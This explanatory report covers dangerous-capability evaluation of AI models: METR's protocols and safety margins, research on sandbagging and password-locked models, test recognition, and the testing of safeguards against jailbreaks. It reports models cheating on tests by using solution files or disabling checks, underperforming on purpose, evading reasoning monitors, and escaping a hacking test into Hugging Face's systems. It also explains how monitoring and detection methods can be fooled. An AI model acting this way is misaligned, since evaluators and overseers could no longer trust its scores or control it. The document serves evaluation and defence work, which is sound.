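Mistaking a refusal or a crashed program for a lack of capability is the most tempting labelling error and the easiest to catch. A reviewer can recognise either one without being an expert, but confirming that a model misunderstood a step in virology takes a virologist. Large tests produce more transcripts than people can read, so the network suggests using language models to scan them and having people label a sample to check whether the scanner is reliable.

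In the November 2025 evaluation, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model lacked. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. (METR usually sets the time horizon at a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%.) METR did not think the change affected its conclusion, and noted that examining only the failures biases the result upwards, since nobody checks for undeserved successes.

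### Red flags, memorised answers and cheating

Before trusting the total score, the evaluator checks how success varies with task difficulty. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If the model often fails easy tasks, the set-up is probably poor. If it solves some very hard ones, a lucky guess may be enough to pass them. Scores that vary widely between attempts at the same task can also indicate a problem. METR gives the example of scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which might mean that the instructions can reasonably be read in two ways or that the software sometimes crashes.

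A development score far above the test score suggests overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. The evaluator may have fitted the scaffold so closely to the development tasks that it hinders the model on other tasks, in which case the test score would be too low. METR's remedy is to run a less closely fitted scaffold on the test set and see whether the model scores higher.

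Memorisation makes the score too high, because a model that saw the solution during training may not be able to solve a similar problem. METR tells evaluators to look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution or a high score despite confused reasoning. If they find it, they drop the task and recalculate the weights of the others. An unusually high score alone is not enough, because a company could otherwise dismiss its model's most alarming successes as memorised. If the total falls significantly after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs, METR also treats that as a sign of gaming.

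Models also cheat, for example by using a solution file left in the test environment or disabling the check they are supposed to satisfy. In November 2025, METR used another model to scan 385 runs for cheating. The model flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

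METR recommends testing the procedure on a reference model whose abilities are already familiar, and in 2024 it suggested GPT-4. If the reference model scores far below expectations, the fault probably lies in the tools, the tasks or the evaluator's technique, and a low score for the new model would be little evidence that it lacks the capability. METR planned to specify the reference model's expected score after a full trial.

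### The report and its two declarations

In the report, the evaluator describes why each imperfect run on the test set fell short, lists the red flags and explains how they dealt with them. METR also asks the evaluator to declare that:

- they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and do not think another team could significantly beat their score;
- they believe any safety margin is large enough, so that the model's projected ability will not turn out to be a significant underestimate.

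The evaluator vouches only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. METR does not expect the evaluator to rule out every possible improvement, because if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might work very well within a week.

Both declarations are limited by what the evaluator knows. An evaluator unfamiliar with the latest methods can honestly sign that they know of no easy improvement. METR's answer is to check the declarations later, by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the projection with what the model turns out to be able to do. A regulator could use a record of these checks to decide whose signature to accept, although the results would come too late for the release being decided.

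### The safety margin

A safety margin is an allowance for improvements made after the test. If R is the best score the evaluator obtained, M the margin and T the threshold, the evaluator can report that the model is below the threshold only if

R + M < T.

R is uncertain because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the argument for release requires 95% confidence, METR's protocol calls for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator can run the tasks again or treat the model as having crossed the threshold. An evaluator who reruns the tasks until the result is favourable must correct for the repeated testing.

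METR's March 2024 experiments are among the few attempts to measure how large M should be. They covered 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions. The raw GPT-4 model, before OpenAI trained it to be an assistant, solved about 5% of them. The June 2023 version solved about 30%. METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about the same gain as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These raised the score to about 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

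A raw or half-trained model therefore needs a much larger margin than a finished product. METR also warned that both figures could be too high or too low. It had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work, which would exaggerate OpenAI's gain, and it lacked full access to the weights, which would limit its own gain. The figures are also dated. METR gave each run a budget of 500,000 tokens and found that scores had levelled off by then, whereas recent models are still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks. An 8-point margin would be hard to defend for a current model tested only on a small budget.

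Evaluators can also express such gains as a multiple of training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary write-up by Eli and Joel from March 2024, calls this the compute-equivalent gain. If a new scaffold helps a model as much as ten times the training compute would have, the gain is 10. UK AISI cites research that puts the gain from elicitation techniques at between 5 and 20. The unit allows comparisons between very different techniques, but an evaluator can convert it into a margin only if they know how much the test score rises with training compute.

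### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 30 of 50 hacking tasks, and has agreed on a margin of 5 tasks for later improvements. An outside evaluator sets the 50 tasks aside and uses other tasks for development.

On the first run, the model solves 12. The evaluator reads the 38 failures and finds 7 spurious ones. In 3 the model refused, in 2 the software cut off the instructions, and in 2 the scoring program rejected a correct answer. Fixing these raises the score to 19. In many of the remaining failures, the model ran out of tokens, so the evaluator returns to the development set and builds a scaffold that handles long tasks better. With that scaffold and a higher token limit, the model solves 27 of the test tasks.

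| Stage | Tasks solved | With the margin | Below 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 12 | 17 | Yes |
| Spurious failures fixed | 19 | 24 | Yes |
| Better scaffold, larger budget | 27 | 32 | No |

The model solved 27 tasks, but adding 5 brings the total to 32, which is over the threshold of 30, so the evaluator cannot report "below threshold". An evaluator who had stopped at either of the earlier stages would have cleared it.

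The margin looks too small, because it allows 5 tasks for all later improvements and one round of work has just added 8. The evaluator could not honestly declare it sufficient without a good reason to think the next round would add much less. They also changed the scaffold and the budget together, so they do not know which one helped. Testing them separately would show whether an actor could get most of the gain by increasing the budget alone.

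The score also depends partly on chance. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of similar hacking tasks, a score of 27 is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20 to 34 out of 50. That range includes 30 even before the evaluator adds the margin. Running the same tasks more times would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not the uncertainty from having only 50 tasks. The top of the range plus the margin would stay below 30 only if the model had solved about 17 tasks or fewer.

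The company could fairly object that the evaluator read the test failures before building the new scaffold, so overfitting may account for part of the score of 27. Testing the model on new tasks would resolve this objection. Returning to the earlier score of 19 is not a solution, because the evaluator now has good reason to think it was too low. Until the new tasks are run, the evaluator can accurately report that the model solved 27 of 50 tasks with the stated methods and budget, and that the test did not show it to be below the threshold. The company can apply the stronger safeguards or pay for more evidence.

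### How METR's reports work now

METR's protocol of 2024 converted task scores into a number of hours. It grouped tasks into levels, so that tasks at level 0 take a person 1 to 4 minutes, tasks at level 1 take 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. Adding up the success rates at all levels gives a total L, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

A model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the last two has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR thought that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action. It did not think it could defend a less cautious threshold.

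By November 2025, METR was fitting a curve to success rates on 170 tasks instead, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well past an hour. METR also replaced the fixed margin with a forecast. It estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models, assumed that OpenAI might have had a similar model internally 60 days before, and took a value near the top of the resulting projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR set an upper limit of 20 hours to allow for other ways of making the forecast. It judged that even a model at that limit would be unable to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to keep itself running independently while people tried to shut it down.

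That judgement also relied on written assurances from OpenAI, which METR did not verify. In one, OpenAI said it had shared every elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. Under the 2024 guidelines, the evaluator was supposed to vouch for much the same thing.

METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust, and the November forecast can't be properly checked against them, since 11 hours is within the 20-hour limit and 71 is far outside it. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark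 scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks that same month, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and said it would need to build more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with its own tests. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 later that month on five tasks and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its finding of a substantial improvement mainly on one constrained model-training task and on what Anthropic had told it.

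These recent reports concern AI research and software, so they do not show that tests of hacking or biology have reached the same point. But the 2024 method sets a useful limit only when a model's failures are genuine, and a model that solves nearly every task leaves few failures to examine. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR now supplements its model tests with assessments of whole companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates these assessments to February–March and August–October 2026. In them, METR can draw on much more internal information about how a company's staff use the models and how much the models speed up its research.

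## When a model underperforms on purpose or recognises the test

METR's way of sorting failures assumes that the model was trying. If the model gave wrong answers on purpose, a failure could look just like a misunderstanding of the subject, and a reviewer would still count it as a failure. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues, a safety case that relies only on behavioural tests has to assume that the model cooperated.

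A developer could cause a score that is too low by training a model to fail certain tasks so that it passes an audit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A developer could also do this by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may leave a model that has the knowledge but doesn't show it. A model may also choose to underperform because a low score serves some goal. Sandbagging includes both underperformance caused by the developer and underperformance chosen by the model. Even a model with no such goal may recognise a test and behave differently from how it would with real users.

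Safeguards can also distort a score. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answer public requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and users got a notice saying so. An outsider testing the public product on those subjects would have measured Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes other safeguards, covering the development of advanced language models, that worked without a notice. Anthropic (2026) later changed how these safeguards behave, according to the 11 June changelog of Fable 5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Without a notice, a tester could easily mistake a safeguard's effect for the limit of the model's ability.

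*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with first showing that leading models could sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when told to. The models failed tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on others. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* later reported that GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid losing capabilities, in order to achieve a long-term goal. The goals that testers wrote into the model's instructions strongly influenced this behaviour, so the result does not show how often it happens in ordinary tests. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in 2026, although monitoring can only find cases that leave a trace. Models that intend to underperform can also fail to do so. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness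 in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on programming tasks, then produced correct code.

### Password-locked models

Sandbagging is hard to measure because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, nobody may know what the model can really do. Researchers get around this by training a model to hide an ability. The model learns to answer as well as it can when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Researchers then use the score with the password as a target and measure how much of it a method recovers without the password.

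Greenblatt and colleagues trained several models of about 7 billion weights to do poorly at programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code unless the prompt contained a password. They then trained these locked models on correct answers. On tasks that require a long answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one subject also recovered ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

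The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often well below their true ability. The researchers noted that this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude.

If evaluators don't have correct answers but can recognise them, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding mistakes. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never answered correctly, so there were almost no successes to reward.

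In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models, including putting examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and training it on correct answers. The methods that retrain the model generally worked best, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

### The UK institute's auditing game

Those researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators who didn't know could tell. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The two sandbaggers were Cedar, which underperformed on almost everything, and Oak, which underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. Baobab, Maple and Yew were honest, but Baobab and Maple had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning,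 that were meant to look suspicious. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for all three honest models.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, including Yew, a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. They wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

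The second phase gave them 80 more hours and allowed training. For each test, they trained a model repeatedly on one correct answer from a stronger model and looked for a jump in its score. They raised their probability for Cedar from 25% to 96% because its scores rose so much. They also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks, and lowered their probability for Oak from 93% to 49%. In the end they got two of the five models right, slightly worse than the average result from tossing a coin for each.

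More time would have helped the auditors. When the researchers later trained Oak on one correct hacking solution, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the size of the gain from training is a poor guide to how much a model was hiding. Training also improved the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which was partly why the auditors continued to suspect it.

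The example also had to come from the right kind of task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking. Training the models not to refuse did not help with either model, though it had worked in earlier studies that used material closer to the tests.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it is often enough for a release decision, because an evaluator who trains the model on correct answers and reports the higher score does not need to settle whether the model was holding back. If the concern is theft of the weights, the higher score is the relevant one. For customers who can't fine-tune the model, that score may overstate what they could get, so the evaluator should also report the score from before training.

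### When nobody can supply correct answers

For open-ended research, there may be no one who can write a model answer. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested whether weaker models could do the teaching. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming, which it did in up to 90% of cases. One of the teachers was moderately weak (GPT-4o-mini) and the other very weak (Llama 3.1-8B). The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* gives these results:

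| Training method | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the moderately weak teacher's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak teacher's answers | Only 40% in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no real gain in mathematics |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, even with the very weak teacher | 88–99% |
| Imitating ten answers known to be correct | 83–99% |

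Reinforcement learning failed on its own because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak grader. Imitation broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it produced some good answers that reinforcement learning could reward. Jang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could fail to bring out a planted hidden ability that training on good examples recovered quickly.

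The last row of the table is the most useful for tests of dangerous capabilities, because an outside evaluator testing virology or hacking skills can probably get ten expert solutions, even if hundreds would be too expensive.

### Checks that don't retrain the model

The easiest check to run uses only the model's answers, and comes from psychologists' tests for patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers will score near chance, so a much lower score means they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and luck alone would produce 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time. However, when researchers told small models to underperform, none of 12 test conditions produced a score significantly below chance, so a score near chance doesn't rule out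 deliberate underperformance. One model mostly picked particular positions in the list of options, whatever they contained.

Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning. This works best when the model plans its failure in writing, and Jang and colleagues detected their planted sandbaggers this way. A model that has learned to fail out of habit may not plan the failure at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

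Another approach is to add random noise to the weights. Noise normally lowers a score, but the score may rise if the noise disrupts whatever is causing the failures. Taylor and colleagues had found that the best noisy score reached about twice the normal one in models that had only received an instruction to sandbag. In Cedar and Oak, the best noisy score averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. This difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on.

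A probe is a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that tends to accompany false statements. In the auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives in Baobab, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the result.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, went further and edited the activity. They ran small models with and without the sandbagging, and took the average difference in internal activity between the two conditions. Then they ran the sandbagging model again, and at a single layer reset its activity along that difference to the honest value. They measured recovery as

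R = (edited score − sandbagging score) / (honest score − sandbagging score).

An R of 1 means the edit closed the whole gap. The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed on a harder kind of lock that changes the model's processing across many layers. A second technique worked on that lock, but it reused stored activity from a prompt containing the password. An outside evaluator would not have the password, and, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, an evaluator who had it would not need elicitation. The tests were easy multiple-choice science questions, so the 96% is weak evidence of how well the edit would work on long hacking tasks.

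These methods differ a lot in what the company has to provide.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with chance | Ordinary use | Many multiple-choice questions |
| Read the reasoning | The full text of the reasoning | A model that plans in writing |
| Train on correct answers | Fine-tuning | A few good answers to the same kind of task |
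| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | A reliable grader, and a model that sometimes succeeds |
| Add noise | The weights | Many repeated runs |
| Use probes | Internal activity | Examples known to be honest, for comparison |
| Edit internal activity | Reading and changing it | A condition in which the model answers honestly |

### Whether planted sandbagging is a fair substitute

Researchers made all the models in these experiments fail, and sandbagging that arises without their intervention might be harder to undo. A password lock can be a simple rule on top of an intact ability, which may make it easier to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with tiny models. Those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, though the number was still small. A model with its own reasons to fail might also adapt to the evaluator's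 efforts.

Some methods for recovering a sandbagging model's ability may succeed for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, researchers told a model to sandbag on olympiad mathematics and then tried to recover its ability by training it on other subjects. The paper reports that the methods that worked had mostly taught the model to ignore its instructions, including the one to sandbag. Those methods would not help with a model that sandbags without being told to.

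On the other hand, natural sandbagging might be easier to spot. Specialists trained Cedar to fail convincingly, so it didn't have to work out when or how. A model that had to decide this for itself might reveal the decision in its reasoning or make clumsy mistakes. In a trial round of the auditing game, one sandbagger, trained on examples written under instructions to underperform, sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. The auditors caught it and accused none of the honest models.

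Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* predicts that training will easily stop sandbagging in some fields and has little hope of stopping it in others, though it calls this view highly uncertain. The experiments are consistent with that prediction. Their good results with training come from short tasks with clear answers, where training should work best. Detection did poorly in them, but it was tested on models built to escape it.

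### What evaluators report about test recognition

There is more direct evidence about test recognition, because models often mention it and evaluators can ask. In February 2026, Anthropic published results from the UK AI Security Institute in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The institute had spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage safety research, and it compared three models:

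| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model mentioned a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly picked which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often but was the best at recognising them, so an evaluator who counted only mentions would have got the trend backwards. The institute found no sabotage, but warned that the model might behave differently given a real opportunity.

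Apollo Research examined early versions of the same model and declined to give a formal assessment. It had seen no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was in a test. Apollo judged that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments, and stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). In October 2025, Anthropic had similarly withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios from its own tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised them so often, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison (2025).

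Testing later models has been no easier. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour. After observing GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, METR warned that it could become more worried if future models behaved much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

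Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and another in which adding or removing statements about being in a test made little difference to the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as it would with real users. This again requires access to the model's internals.

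Most of this evidence concerns alignment, where a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Recognising a test should lower a capability score only if the model has some reason to do badly, and it could equally make the model try harder. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into part of the company Hugging Face's systems. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that the models were pursuing a higher score. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 is therefore not a reason to discard that model's scores on hacking or biology tests.

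A model that can tell training from deployment could, however, undermine the most successful remedy for sandbagging. When Ryd and colleagues repeated their experiment with such a model, the combined method with the very weak teacher recovered only 36% of true performance in mathematics, down from 88%, and 60% in science, down from 99%. The model could answer correctly during training, which left little to correct, and then sandbag again afterwards. Evaluators who use this method therefore need to keep the instructions and format the same in training as in the final test.

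## Testing what users can get from the released system

A trustworthy capability score shows what a model could do for someone without safeguards, but customers of a hosted model also encounter its trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. Developers usually assess capabilities first, then safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, describes a first stage that tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, a second stage tests whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. Outside testers can take part in both stages.

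Testing only the released product can't replace the first stage of testing. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has dangerous knowledge, and that knowledge matters as soon as a safeguard fails. For this reason, Anthropic ran its expert tests and its trials with people for Mythos Preview on a helpful-only version, with the safeguards against harmful answers removed.

The two results can be far apart. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the most capable model it had evaluated on hacking tasks, but Fable 5 does about as well as the older Opus 4.8 because it sends such requests to that model. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

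### Reading the two results together

| | Safeguards hold up in testing | Safeguards fail in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | Release is defensible, and the company may be able to loosen the safeguards | Release is defensible only if the low ability score is trustworthy |
| High ability | Hosted release is defensible while the safeguards keep working and nobody steals the weights | The company should hold back general release, or limit it to vetted partners, until the safeguards improve |

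Companies relax safeguards when a model's ability is low. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. That is reasonable, but it makes safety depend more on the ability test. If someone publishes a better scaffold a month later, a model that tested as low in ability can become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, without any change to its weights.

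A leading hosted model usually falls in the bottom left box, which requires the most upkeep because the company has to keep both its safeguards and its weight security working for as long as the model is available. If the company publishes the weights, only the rows of the table matter, since anyone can then remove the safeguards.

Nearly any safeguard fails if a skilled person works on it for long enough, so a useful test result has to state how much skill and time it took, not just whether the safeguard held up or failed.

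### What a safeguard test measures

The tester first needs a claim that a test could disprove. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic said its standard required measures that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic took this to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and putting significant obstacles in the way. It expected that someone seeking this help would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

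One harmful answer doesn't refute that claim. A universal jailbreak is a more serious failure. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests, so someone who has one can get help repeatedly.

Outside testers can check the company's safeguard tests or attack the product with their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a reviewer who works only from documents sees how the safeguards are meant to work, but not how they perform under stress, so testers have to run at least some attacks themselves.

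AISI does this by posing as an attacker and recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives these figures:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies, same kind of misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
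| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows the trend that people usually quote, a roughly 40-fold rise in the effort an attack required. The tester also had to develop a new attack for the newer model, whereas a publicly known weakness had been enough for the older one. But this trend covers only two models and one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. The other rows show that a company can't assume the result holds for a different product or kind of harm.

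By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. All of these systems would have failed a pass-or-fail test, which would not have shown that one took ten minutes to jailbreak and another took seven hours.

More capable models aren't necessarily better defended. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

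Hours of expert work may not remain a good measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, testers also need to report how much computation and how many requests an attack takes. AISI had listed no newer edition of its trends report by late November 2026, so the figures in the table are about a year old.

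#### How serious a failure is, and how long it lasts

A jailbreak that unlocks one mildly improper answer shouldn't count the same as one that unlocks answers across a whole subject. In July 2026 Anthropic pointed out that companies and governments had no agreed way of describing the difference, and proposed a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand, and measures, among other things, how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how broad the gain is. A shared scale would make it easier to write a release condition that allows narrow failures but not general ones. But a company has an interest in grading its own product's failures as minor, so an outside tester should do the grading or at least check it.

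How quickly the company notices and repairs a failure matters as much as how hard the failure was to find. Suppose someone needs help for six weeks, and finding a jailbreak takes seven hours. Those seven hours are enough if the company never notices. But if the company blocks each jailbreak within a day, and the next is no harder to find, the same person needs about 42 jailbreaks, which take about 290 hours to find, and risks losing the account each time. Testers should therefore record whether monitoring caught them, how long that took, and whether the repair also stopped close variants of the attack. If the company exempts testers' accounts from closure, the test leaves out one of the main safeguards.

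Testers should also measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a product that refused everything would pass any attack test. Companies adjust how strict the safeguards are after release. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 hands to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking everyday health and educational questions. The change doesn't show that dangerous requests got through, but a safeguard test from July no longer describes the product customers use. A release condition would need to specify which changes require a new test.

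Even good safeguards mostly delay misuse. AISI expects models with any given ability to keep getting cheaper to build, which makes it harder to ensure that every such model is well defended. Strong safeguards on the best models can still give defenders time to prepare before misuse becomes cheap and easy.

### Why harmful text is not enough

A safeguard test usually stops when the model produces something its maker forbids. AISI cautions that such a result doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should therefore measure uplift.

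They have three complaints about current practice. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models become more capable, so a company can present ordinary progress as safety progress. Evaluators who involve people mostly have them judge the model's answers rather than try to use those answers. And reports of attacks on safeguards rarely include a comparison with what the same person could have done with a search engine, so nobody can tell how much the model added.

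The argument is persuasive for harmful tasks that a person has to carry out, such as growing a pathogen. It is weaker where the model can do most of the work itself, as in some cyberattacks. In those cases, testing the model alone is faster and probably closer to the worst case. Harmful text is also useful evidence about safeguards. If a company has promised to block certain answers, an answer that gets through shows that the safeguards failed, even if nobody could have used it.

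### How a trial estimates uplift

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work either with the model or with ordinary resources, usually the internet with AI tools blocked. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. If people chose their own group, those already good at using AI might choose the model, and researchers would mistake their skill for the model's effect.

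Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. The estimated uplift is

p₁ − p₀,

and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ],

where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the groups. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

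Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, U, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks scored in different ways, but it doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5 and adds four successes per 100 people, while a rise from 30% to 60% gives a U of only 2 and adds 30. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial an infinite ratio can easily be due to luck. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 60% chance that nobody in a control group of 25 can do it.

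*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for studies of this kind because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity estimated or even the direction of the effect. A release condition should specify all three.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether participants contributed anything or simply passed on the model's answer.

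#### Why rare successes make trials large

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = k × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (p₁ − p₀)².

At the usual two-sided 5% significance level, k is about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 13 for a 95% chance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People per group, 80% chance | People per group, 95% chance |
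|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 130 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 715 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | 3,834 |
| 1% | 5% | 282 | 467 |

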